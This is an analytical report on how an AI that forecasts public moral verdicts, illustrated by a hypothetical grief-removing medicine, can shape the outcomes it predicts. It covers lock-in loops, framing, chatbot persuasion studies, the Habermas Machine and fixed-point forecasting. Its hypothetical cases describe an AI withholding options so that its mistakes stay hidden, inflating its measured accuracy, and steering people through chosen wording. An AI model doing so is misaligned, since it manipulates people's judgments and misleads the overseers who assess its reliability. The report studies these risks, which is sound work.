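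People do not always rationalize a change. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) contrasts rationalization with reactance, in which people resist policies that restrict their freedom. Laurin's earlier research suggests that people rationalize what they feel stuck with. If so, permanent clinics would raise acceptance more than a one-year trial that the public could end. Unlike with a smoking ban, anyone can decline the grief treatment, so its opponents would be stuck only with living among people who take it.

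How much attitudes change also depends on the issue. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, support for abortion rights in the United States rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, while the ruling on same-sex marriage had less effect on attitudes. Tankard and Paluck, as described earlier, found no reliable change in people's own attitudes after the same-sex marriage ruling. An AI that assumed people would always get used to its inventions would sometimes be wrong, but it would learn this from their objections.

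### Withholding the option

If the AI shelves the grief treatment, nobody objects. People never hear of the treatment, so there is no judgment to compare with the forecast.

Doctors face a version of this problem with coma patients. In *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter* (2021), Mayli Mertens describes a patient called Chris, who dies after his doctors act on tests that predict a "poor outcome", which could mean death or a prolonged disorder of consciousness. If he would have recovered with continued treatment, the forecast was transformative. If he would have died anyway, it was operative. The medical record is the same in both cases, with a poor outcome predicted and then observed.

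Researchers usually check a medical test by comparing old results with what later happened to the patients. Here that comparison always confirms the test, because doctors acted on the result. Mertens, who developed the argument in a longer paper with Owen King, Michel van Putten and Marianne Boenink, concludes that the operative cases, in which the patient would have died anyway, also matter. Even if every case were operative, doctors could not know that or learn which results to distrust.

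The comparison with the grief treatment is not exact, because an AI can bring back a shelved treatment but Chris's doctors cannot reverse his death. However, his family can question the prognosis and ask for more time, while nobody will do so for an option that only the AI knows about.

If mourners learn that the AI has withheld the treatment, the sour-grapes effect may lead them to decide that it would have been wrong to want it. A poll taken then would support the AI's forecast, even though the same people might have accepted the treatment if it had been available.

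A self-defeating forecast is easier to catch than a self-fulfilling one. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) gives an example based on a study of pneumonia patients in Pittsburgh. Patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die because doctors had been sending them straight to intensive care. A program trained on those records would rate them as low-risk. If doctors relied on the program and sent them home, more of them would die, and the doctors would notice something was wrong.

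In the other case, an employment office predicts which workers will stay unemployed for a long time, and some policymakers want to save training places by refusing them to the workers at highest risk. Without training, more of these workers stay unemployed, so the predictions look accurate. In Swiss data that Zezulka and Genin studied earlier, the workers at highest risk were less likely to get the most effective programs, although they stood to benefit most. Accuracy can therefore stay high "for the wrong reason", as Zezulka and Genin put it, and officials may take it as proof that the unemployment could not have been prevented.

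### A hundred options

An example with invented numbers shows how many mistakes can go unnoticed. Suppose an AI creates 100 options and forecasts whether most people will accept each one. It introduces the 60 it expects people to accept and withholds the other 40. People would have accepted 45 of the 60 anyway. They come to accept another 10 by getting used to them (*habituation*), and they reject 5. They would also have accepted 12 of the 40 withheld options.

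| | Options | Accepted after the AI acts | Would have been accepted at baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 60 | 55 | 45 |
| Withheld | 40 | no verdict | 12 |
| Total | 100 | | 57 |

Anyone who checks the AI's record can see only the options it introduced. It forecast that people would accept 60 of them, and they accepted 55, so its measured accuracy is 92 percent. Judged against the baseline verdicts, it was right about only 45 of the 60, or 75 percent.

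The withheld options lower the AI's overall accuracy. The AI was right about 28 of the 40, or 70 percent, so its accuracy over all 100 options is 73 percent. But an evaluator who took the fact that nobody accepted the withheld options as confirming the forecasts would credit the AI with all 40 and calculate an accuracy of 95 percent.

The AI made 27 mistakes relative to the baseline. Five are obvious because people protest against the options they reject. Another 10 are hidden because people have become used to the options, and the remaining 12 involve options nobody has heard of. If the AI stopped introducing doubtful options, even fewer of its mistakes would be visible, and it would look better still.

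It is hard to say exactly which mistakes to count. Suppose people accept one of the 10 because living with it has shown them benefits that no description could have conveyed. Someone could reasonably say that their later judgment is better and that the AI was right to forecast it. Whether later approval can justify introducing an option is a separate question, which cannot be answered from measured accuracy because the figure is 92 percent either way.

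### When earlier verdicts train the next forecaster

The 60 recorded verdicts may also become training data for a new forecaster. In that data, people accepted 92 percent of options, although they would have accepted only 57 percent of the original 100. The new forecaster would learn from the 10 options people had gotten used to that they accept things of that kind, and it would have no verdicts on the kinds of option the first forecaster withheld. If it introduced more options as a result, people would get used to some of those too, and the next set of data would look even more favorable.

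*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar loop between people and large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models on what people write and prefer, using the models shifts people's views, and the shifted views go into the next round of training. The paper defines *lock-in* as a state in which one set of beliefs or values has become dominant and persistent while the alternatives have faded or disappeared.

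Their mathematical model has *N* − 1 people and one AI, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. In each round, every person makes a noisy measurement. The AI combines everyone's estimates and broadcasts the result, and each person then combines the broadcast with their own measurements. People's one mistake is to treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier estimates, so they count some of their evidence twice. The AI then learns from the resulting estimates and passes that evidence back to them, so they count it again.

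The AI gives each person's estimate a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's estimate a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own evidence. When the AI broadcasts an estimate, each of the *N* − 1 people passes back a fraction λ₂ of the estimate's weight, and the AI counts a fraction λ₁ of what each person passes back. Each round trip therefore multiplies the weight of old evidence by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂.

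If this product is below 1, the repeated evidence fades, and the group settles on the true value as new measurements come in. If it is above 1, the weight of the old evidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add only a steady amount. Chance errors from the early rounds are never corrected, and the group becomes increasingly confident in a false value. Qiu and colleagues prove that the probability of reaching the truth is zero when the product is above 1. In all 15 simulated runs with the product at 1.1, the group ended up with a false value.

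The threshold for lock-in is low when there are many people. With 100 people and one AI, each side only has to give the other slightly more than a tenth of the weight it gives its own evidence, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people may give less weight to a source as the group behind it grows. They also note that the AI may have information from outside its users and that people check facts, both of which work against lock-in.

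A moral verdict may have no true value to measure. The closest substitute is the verdict people would reach from their own experience and reflection, which is roughly the baseline. With that substitute, the model would describe a public that becomes increasingly confident in a judgment its own experience does not support. A forecaster makes the mistake in the model if it is trained on verdicts that earlier forecasts influenced and treats them as independent evidence.

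### Evidence for lock-in

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people with opinions taken from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. The same model played an authority that summarized everyone's opinions and showed them the summary. The four topics included whether population decline is good for future generations. On each topic, opinions converged near either 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, the simulated people began in two opposing camps, and nearly all of them were in the same camp after 200 rounds.

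This shows that the loop can produce agreement, but it is weak evidence of how quickly real people would come to agree. The 100 "people" were copies of one model, and the researchers had told them how much to trust the authority. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) concludes that claims about human platforms need evidence from humans. In its simulated social platform, a feed ranked by votes made posts more alike in wording for both small and large models, but it did not suppress minority views with every model.

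Qiu and colleagues looked for human evidence in WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year through a third-party website. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, kept the 2.5 percent most related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied those concepts were. If the loop exists, variety should fall over time, and the trend should turn downward whenever a model version trained on newer human data replaces an older one.

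Variety in these concepts fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The results for new versions were more consistent: on the main measure, variety took a downward turn at all three dates when a new version replaced an old one. The researchers also followed the most active 1 percent of users. All six estimates for this group pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

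Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. New versions differ from old ones in many ways besides the age of their data, and other things may have changed on the same dates. The measure also tracks which subjects people bring up rather than how they judge them, so it would fall if everyone began asking about euthanasia, even if they disagreed about it as much as ever.

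Later work covers parts of the loop. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites studies in which language models produced less varied text than people do, lost more variety when trained on generated text, and made their users' writing more alike. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulates 100 authors who write with a model's help. Their language became less varied, and the decline was faster and larger when the shared model was repeatedly updated on their writing. Adapting the model to each author preserved some variety. The final diversity score was about 0.057 with no adaptation and 0.171 with the most.

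It is less clear whether personal adaptation would also protect moral opinion. Qiu and colleagues argue that it only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, but their own threshold suggests that it would still help. With one person and one AI, the product is just λ₁λ₂, which exceeds 1 only if at least one of them trusts the other's estimate more than its own evidence. Some people may trust an AI that much, but this condition is much harder to meet than trust of a tenth.

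Contact with other people may also help, though the people in the lock-in model never talk to one another. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites experiments by Shiiku and colleagues in which groups revised stories. AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups of humans and AIs kept a better balance between creativity and diversity.

### Training an AI to expect moral change

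*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier project with the same first author, tried to avoid lock-in by having the AI forecast how values will change. The researchers trained a separate set of language models for each century from the 13th to the 21st, using texts written between 1221 and 2022. Each century's models stand in for the people of that time. The researchers describe a model's values by its answers to 5,104 moral questions, grouped into 19 dimensions.

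In a task called PG-Predict, an AI receives the moral preferences of one century after another and is scored on how closely its values match those of later centuries. The history is fixed, so nothing the AI does can change the values it is trying to forecast.

PG-Coevolve also models the AI's influence on people. In each century, the researchers train the simulated people on both the AI's answers and the answers of the next century's model, which represents the ordinary course of history. The score measures how close the simulated people's values stay to those that historical people went on to hold, so a high score means the AI has not kept the simulated people from changing as historical people did.

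The researchers compared two ways for an AI to follow people's values. It can retrain on the current century's preferences, or it can extend the recent trend and train on the preferences it expects next. They intend the second approach to avoid lock-in, because the AI would rely on predictions of "what the human values would have been without its intervention", which this report calls forecasts of baseline verdicts.

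The results did not clearly favor either approach. On PG-Predict, an AI that only followed current values had the best score, 31.7 out of 45, and the best extrapolating AI scored 31.3. On PG-Coevolve, an extrapolating AI had the best score, 39.0, but an AI that only followed current values scored 38.6 with a different training method. That method left the extrapolating AIs unable to finish the task. The researchers call the results exploratory and far from conclusive.

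PG-Coevolve may also leave out the effect of the AI's influence on its own training data. In the published outline of the procedure, the AI learns in each century from the historical model's answers, not from the simulated people it has already influenced. If the program follows this outline, the task would show how an AI changes people, but not how it misreads people it has changed.

The researchers acknowledge other weaknesses. Their texts are mostly in English, and the models reflected changes in values only to a limited extent. On some basic moral questions, the models for all nine centuries gave similar answers, which makes it easier to score well without predicting any change. The scoring also treats whatever people came to believe later as progress.

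They think new concepts pose a more basic difficulty. An AI can extend a trend in existing attitudes, but new moral ideas seem to have driven much of past progress, and the AI cannot get those ideas from a trend. A forecast about the grief treatment would have the same problem if people came to judge the treatment by moral ideas they do not yet have.

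## How does the way an option is presented change the verdict?

People can't judge the grief treatment until someone describes it. If the AI that invented the treatment also writes the description, it chooses which facts come first, what to compare the treatment with and what to call it. Each choice can change how many people accept the treatment, so the AI can partly control the number it is trying to forecast, even if it keeps the forecast secret, opens no clinics and writes nothing false.

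### Ways to present the same option

The same outcome can sound like a gain or a loss. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One program had a certain result and the other was a gamble. When the researchers described the results as lives saved, most people chose to save 200 for certain. When they described the same results as deaths, most people preferred the gamble to the certain loss of 400. An AI could likewise write that the grief treatment "gives mourners back their ordinary lives" or that it "takes away their grief".

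Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) found that the order in which people judged moral dilemmas also affected their answers, and that professional philosophers were no more resistant to this than anyone else. Someone who has just read about painkillers after surgery may therefore judge the grief treatment more leniently than someone who has just read about a drug that removes guilt.

A default is what happens to people who do nothing. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein (2003) found far higher rates of consent to organ donation in European countries that count people as donors unless they object. Some of that difference may reflect inertia rather than moral approval. An AI that measured acceptance of the grief treatment by counting families who did not refuse it would record inertia as approval.

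The alternatives shown with an option also affect how extreme it looks. Shoppers tend to choose the middle product of three, so a shop can sell more of one product by adding a more extreme one. Moral judgments may not follow the same pattern, but the grief treatment could look moderate beside a drug that erases all memory of the dead person, and drastic beside a weekly meeting with a counselor.

People also judge an option by the category it seems to belong to. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) had people play a game in which they could cooperate or put themselves first. Players cooperated much more often when the researchers called it the "Community Game" than when they called it the "Wall Street Game", although the rules were the same. People may mainly ask whether the grief treatment is safe if the AI calls it a medicine, but whether a mourner ought to want it if the AI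 calls it a mood drug.

Finally, the AI can give reasons. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) studied how reasons affect people's response to a machine's moral opinions. Their 165 participants judged 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some participants answered without hearing anyone else's opinion. Others joined a video call with six people who secretly worked for the researchers and all gave the same answer. The rest heard recorded messages that they believed came from an AI, giving either an answer alone or an answer with one or two sentences of justification. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the answers participants heard went against accepted moral norms.

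According to Venerina and colleagues, people conformed about as much to an AI that gave reasons as to a human majority, and less to an AI that gave only answers. When people faced the human majority on a video call, 56 percent of their spoken answers differed from their private written ones, compared with 2.6 percent when they heard the AI's reasons. The researchers infer that an AI's reasons change people's minds, while a crowd often changes only what they say. But people who feel no pressure from a machine have no motive to say one thing and write another, whether or not it has persuaded them.

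Venerina and colleagues also explain their measure of conformity inconsistently. They counted people as conforming when their answers were close to a set of "predicted" answers, but they say those predicted answers came from the group that heard no other opinions. Taken literally, a small distance would mean that someone had resisted the AI. The interviews suggest that the researchers' interpretation is right, since several people who heard reasons described the AI as knowledgeable about ethics, while people who heard bare answers called it soulless or undertrained. The result still needs a replication with a clearer measure.

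### One treatment, four descriptions

An example with invented numbers shows how this control affects a forecast. Suppose the AI writes four descriptions of the grief treatment and shows each to a different group of randomly chosen people.

| Description | Share who accept |
|---|---|
| "A medicine that removes a person's grief for someone who has died" | 38% |
| "A medicine that removes a person's grief for someone who has died and leaves their memories intact" | 46% |
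| "A medicine that relieves the pain of bereavement and leaves people's memories intact" | 55% |
| "Recovery support for bereaved people, some of whom now take sleeping pills: a medicine that relieves their pain and leaves their memories intact" | 61% |

All four descriptions are accurate. If the AI forecasts 38 percent and then gives the public the first description, its forecast comes true. It can do the same with 46, 55 or 61 percent by choosing the matching description. An AI instructed to offer only what most people accept could also defend either offering the option or withholding it, because only two of the descriptions produce a majority in favor.

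A second AI knows the same four figures but has to name a single number before someone else picks a description at random. If it says 50 percent, it will be wrong by 12, 4, 5 or 11 points, an average of 8, and no other number would give a smaller average error. The AI that writes the description has no error, although it understands people no better. Gaining accuracy by changing the outcome instead of predicting it better is called *steering*.

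The example also shows that "the verdict on the treatment" is undefined until someone chooses a description. The same is true of the baseline verdict, since people would have heard the treatment described in particular words even without a forecast.

One response is to use the most complete description. This would rule out the first, which omits that patients keep their memories. It would not settle the choice between the second and third, which mention the same medicine and the same memories but differ by 9 points. The second says that the medicine removes grief, and the third says that it relieves pain. People who disagree about the treatment also disagree about whether grief is just a kind of pain, so neither wording is clearly neutral.

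Another response is to take the average, which is 50 percent, but the average depends on which descriptions are on the list. If the AI wrote three more versions of the fourth description and each also had 61 percent acceptance, the average would rise to about 55 percent without any change in the treatment or in anyone's values.

### Chatbots that try to change a moral judgment

An AI that talks to people can use a different description for each person and adjust it as they reply. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied how such conversations affect moral ratings. They showed 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong eight examples of questionable behavior, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. Participants rated each one from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), then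 rated it again after talking with a chatbot for five minutes.

In four of the eight conversations, the chatbot tried to change the participant's rating. It argued for a more lenient judgment if the rating was above 5, for a stricter one if it was below 5, and in a randomly chosen direction if it was exactly 5. In the other four conversations, a chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight examples again.

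| What the chatbot did | Average rating before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Talked about something else (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues say that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, citing a rise in Cohen's *d*, which divides a change by a measure of how much the ratings vary. It rose from 1.58 to 2.27 for strictness (the abstract gives 2.07 instead of 2.27) and from 0.83 to 1.05 for leniency. But the ratings themselves barely moved after the first day, and the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant. The study is better evidence that the changes lasted for two weeks than that they grew.

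The sample is small, especially for strictness, where only 26 returning participants had given a rating low enough for the chatbot to argue in that direction. The researchers also picked examples that pilot participants had rated near the middle of the scale, so that ratings could move either way. People might be harder to sway on a question where nearly everyone agrees.

The ratings could have shifted even without the chatbot's influence. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, but unusually high or low ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people rate the same thing twice. The comparison conversations might not show this drift, because their ratings started near the middle on average, so upward and downward drift would largely have canceled out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out.

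The study also had no comparison conversation in which the chatbot discussed the moral example without taking a side, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the chatbot's arguments and how much from thinking about the example for five minutes. Participants may have noticed the attempt to influence them. The researchers infer that they did not, since people found both chatbots about equally likable and convincing.

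### How long persuasion lasts

A much larger study of political opinions, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), found that the effect of a conversation fades. It included four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition moved people 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent for different groups of human persuaders.

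Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage came from the amount of information it could provide. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because it is a correlation between group averages.

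Accurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as inaccurate ones, and people could barely tell the two apart. Requiring the AI to say only true things about the grief treatment would protect people from being misled about the facts, but it probably would not stop the AI from influencing their judgment, because the AI could still choose which true facts to mention.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers got new ratings from 2,782 participants. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The two weeks in Teng and colleagues' study may therefore have been too short to show a similar decline. Changes in moral judgments might last longer than changes in policy opinions, but nobody has followed them for long enough to know.

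A temporary change could still have permanent effects if a decision came before it faded. Suppose a legislature votes on the grief treatment in the week when the AI's description has raised acceptance from 46 to 55 percent. By the time the description's effect fades, the clinics have opened and people are getting used to them, which may keep acceptance high.

The AI models in these experiments were instructed to persuade, whereas an AI describing its own inventions might not be. Participants were also paid to take part in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, longer than many people would spend on a description of a new medicine. But the conversations changed what people did as well as what they said. In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. An AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while professional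 canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

### When people ask for the verdict

Outside experiments, people often ask an AI what is right before it has tried to influence them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team used a language model to rate each conversation for "value judgment distortion potential", the risk that the AI's values will replace the user's own because the user has left moral judgments to it.

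Severe cases were rare, occurring in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Milder cases were more common where the subject was personal. Moderate or severe cases of three kinds of risk (to people's beliefs, values and actions) occurred in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1 percent of those about software development. In the moderate and severe cases involving values, users typically asked questions such as "am I wrong" and seldom disputed the answer. The AI most often responded by judging someone's character. In some of the severe cases it described partners with words like "toxic" or "gaslighting". A user who accepts one of these labels may also be accepting a verdict on the person.

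The study measures the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues did not detect any conversation in which a user's values had actually been distorted, but their method could find this only if the user came to regret a judgment and mentioned it in the same conversation. The absence of cases is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't happen. The ratings were also approximate. More than 95 percent were within one level of a human's rating, but there were only four levels. A question like "am I wrong?" doesn't always mean someone has given up their own judgment, since people ask their friends the same thing.

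Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. This is a concern for any AI whose training rewards approval.

### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, unlike the AIs in the experiments described so far, predicts how people will respond to several statements and uses the predictions to decide which one to show them. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built it at Google DeepMind to write statements that a group of people with different opinions can all endorse (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

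About five people at a time each privately write a short paragraph giving their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model uses these paragraphs to write 16 candidate statements. A second model predicts from each person's paragraph how they would rank the statements. The machine then combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to produce several winners, which the participants rank themselves.

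Each participant then privately criticizes the statement the group ranked highest. The machine uses these criticisms to write new statements and again uses a simulated election to choose which ones the participants rank. Finally, the participants choose between the top-ranked original statement and the top-ranked revised one.

Participants preferred the machine's statement to those of trained human mediators, who could earn a bonus, 56 percent of the time. They also preferred the revised statement to the original in about two-thirds of cases.

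The machine also changed what people thought about the questions. Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side, so a group that splits four to one scores 60. After using the machine, groups scored about 8 points higher on average. One member of a five-person group switching to the majority side raises the score by 40 points, so the average change equals one person switching in every five groups. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23 percent to 39 percent.

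Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without the machine, and their agreement did not change, so the machine's statements must have had an effect that the opinions alone did not. Tessler and colleagues see this as the benefit of mediation, because a good statement of common ground lets people move closer together. Someone worried about steering could take the same result as evidence that people responded to the machine's wording rather than to the other members' views.

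Tessler and colleagues tested whether the machine pulled people towards the majority view or towards the "agree" side of a question. They found no relationship between how many statements favoring the majority a group saw and how far it moved in that direction. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, opinions moved in a consistent direction on several questions. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent. But groups that saw more statements on the "agree" side did not move significantly further towards agreeing.

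Other findings support the idea that the machine helps people deliberate. Its first statements gave minority opinions about as much weight as their share of the group (29 percent), and its revised statements gave them more (36 percent). In an exploratory analysis, views also converged when a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, which suggests that mediation in general produces the convergence. In a press report that appears in Equality by Lot's *Nobel prize winning AI technology creates the “Habermas machine”* (2024), Tessler said the researchers had trained the model to mediate, not to persuade.

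But a model can influence people without being trained to persuade them. The researchers trained the machine to find statements that people will endorse, and nothing in that goal discourages it from changing their opinions in the process. Each statement that participants saw had also been chosen over 15 others that they never saw. As with an option that an AI sets aside, nobody can tell whether the group would have preferred one of the discarded statements, or how reading it would have affected the group's opinions.

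Some critics object to the process even if its statements are fair. *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary on the Habermas Machine in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships that are essential to democratic participation. People who use the machine write to a computer and never talk to each other. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that participants lose the chance to build relationships, but point out that the format also prevents confident speakers from dominating and is faster than using a human mediator.

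The checks for bias can't show whether the machine steers its users, because the researchers didn't control which way the statements leaned. A more direct test would start with one set of opinions and find two statements that the group is predicted to like equally, one leaning towards each side of the question. The researchers would show one statement to some groups and the other to similar groups. If people's opinions shifted towards whichever statement they saw, the machine's choice between the two would affect what the group came to believe.

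## Is there always a forecast that stays true once people know it?

To allow for the effect of its published forecast on how many people accept the grief treatment, the AI has to find a number that will still be right after people have read it and reacted. Economists once disagreed about whether such a number could exist. The mathematics they used to answer the question applies to moral verdicts as well as to prices and elections.

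### Morgenstern's objection

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a book arguing that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics. One of his several reasons, according to the blog post *It Is "In Principle" Impossible to Use Economic Theory and Statistics* (2020), was that economists' samples were too small and too varied to support general conclusions. He also claimed that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in Friedman's *Fortune Tellers*, 2014), a problem that would remain even with perfect data.

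Morgenstern compared forecasting to the struggle between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty. Each man tries to guess what the other will do, knowing that the other is doing the same. Morgenstern thought that more participants would make the problem worse, because their guesses and reactions would form an endless chain.

The grief treatment seems to lead to the same chain. The AI privately predicts that 40 percent of people will accept the treatment, but if it publishes that figure, some readers change their minds and only 35 percent accept. It could publish 35 percent instead, but people would react to that too, so every correction seems to require another.

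The comparison with Holmes is misleading in that Moriarty wants Holmes to guess wrong, while most people who read a forecast of moral opinion don't care whether it turns out to be right. They may conform to it, draw inferences from it, or resist being told what they will think. Those reactions could happen to leave some forecast true.

### The 1954 replies

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) reached a similar result for prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, published the same year as Herbert Simon's proof about election forecasts. They distinguished a private prediction, which the forecaster keeps secret, from a public one, which can change the outcome. They asked when a public prediction will come true even though people react to it.

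The answer depends on the *response function* g(p), the share of people who accept the option when the published forecast of that share is p. If publishing a forecast of 40 percent leads 35 percent to accept, then g(0.40) = 0.35. A forecast stays true after publication if g(p) = p, which makes p a *fixed point* of g.

Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani showed that there is always a fixed point if g is continuous, which means that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in acceptance. When the forecast is a single number, the proof uses d(p) = g(p) − p, the amount by which acceptance exceeds the forecast. Acceptance cannot be below 0, so d(0) is zero or positive. It cannot be above 1, so d(1) is zero or negative. If d(0) is zero, then 0 is a fixed point, and if d(1) is zero, then 1 is. Otherwise d starts positive and ends negative, and because it is continuous, it must be zero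 at some p in between, where g(p) = p.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the subject in machine learning, give a version of the argument that can be drawn. In a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 1, the two are equal on the diagonal. A line showing the outcome for each forecast starts on the left edge and ends on the right edge. If it is drawn inside the square without lifting the pencil, it must touch the diagonal, and the forecast at that point stays true once people know it.

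The 1954 papers relied on a more general theorem by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, which also covers forecasts of several numbers at once. For example, the AI might forecast acceptance of the grief treatment, of a drug that removes guilt and of a drug that removes fear, with each result depending on all three forecasts. If the responses are continuous, there is at least one set of three forecasts that will all come true once people know them.

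### Three ways the public might respond

Nobody has measured a response function for a moral verdict, so the following examples are invented. In each, p is the published forecast.

A conforming public moves towards the side that the forecast puts ahead:

g(p) = 0.40 + 0.5(p − 0.5)

A forecast of 50 percent puts neither side ahead, so acceptance stays at its baseline of 40 percent. Every 10 points above or below 50 moves acceptance 5 points in the same direction. Publishing the private estimate of 40 percent therefore lowers acceptance to 35 percent. The fixed point satisfies p = 0.40 + 0.5(p − 0.5), which simplifies to 0.5p = 0.15, so the only forecast that comes true is 30 percent.

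A contrary public moves the other way, with a slope of −0.5 instead of 0.5:

g(p) = 0.40 − 0.5(p − 0.5)

Publishing 40 percent now yields 45 percent, because some people react against the expected rejection. The fixed point is about 43 percent.

In a majority-following public, 10 percent of people accept the treatment whatever they read and 10 percent reject it whatever they read. The other 80 percent lean strongly towards whichever side the forecast puts ahead:

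g(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p³/(p³ + (1 − p)³)

| Published forecast | Conforming public | Contrary public | Majority-following public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| 30% | 30% | 50% | 16% |
| 40% | 35% | 45% | 28% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 70% | 50% | 30% | 84% |
| 90% | 60% | 20% | 90% |

The majority-following public has three fixed points, near 10, 50 and 90 percent. If the AI announced that about 90 percent of these people would accept the treatment, a poll would confirm the forecast, but a poll would also have confirmed a forecast of about 10 percent. Both forecasts would be accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to choose between them. That leaves open which one a trained system would settle on.

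The middle fixed point is unstable. If the AI publishes 51 percent instead of 50, about 52.4 percent accept, so people's reaction magnifies the error. Near 10 or 90 percent, the reaction shrinks small errors, so a forecast that is slightly off still turns out nearly correct.

### Correcting the forecast step by step

The philosopher Roger Buck, who gave the earlier example of the wheat forecast, read the 1954 theorem as describing a sequence of corrections. The forecaster publishes a number, sees people falsify it, adjusts it, and tries again. If the numbers converge, the forecaster eventually reaches one that stays true after people know it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that Buck had misunderstood the theorem.

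With the conforming public, repeatedly changing the forecast to match the last result would work. Publishing 40 percent gives 35, publishing 35 gives 32.5, and publishing 32.5 gives 31.25, so each step halves the distance to the fixed point at 30. But a fixed point can exist even when the corrections don't approach it. Suppose a more contrary public responds according to g(p) = 0.9 − p, for forecasts up to 90 percent. A first forecast of 45 percent would come true. If the AI instead starts at 40, the result is 50, and publishing 50 gives 40, so the forecasts alternate between 40 and 50 forever.

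The theorem therefore concerns a forecaster who already knows g and solves the equation before publishing. This answers Morgenstern's worry about an endless chain, because the AI can go straight to the number where the chain would stop. The theorem doesn't help an AI that can only discover g by publishing forecasts, since its early forecasts will be wrong and will still influence people.

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, found similar cycles in a model where people, rather than forecasters, make the corrections. He calls people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do "hermits" (such as drivers avoiding a busy road) and people who copy what they expect others to do "trackers" (such as depositors in a bank run). If everyone is a hermit and fully corrects their expectations after each mistake, behavior swings back and forth forever.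 If they correct only partially, the swings die out. Partial correction would help the AI in the same way. After publishing 40 percent and seeing 50, it could publish the midpoint, 45 percent, which is exactly right for that public.

### When the response jumps

The proof fails if a small change in the forecast can make the outcome jump. Suppose that opponents of the grief treatment will campaign against it only if the AI forecasts that a majority will accept it. If the AI publishes a forecast of 50 percent or less, they don't campaign and 60 percent accept. If it publishes a higher forecast, they campaign and 40 percent accept. No forecast comes true, and the best the AI can do is forecast 50 percent and be wrong by 10 points.

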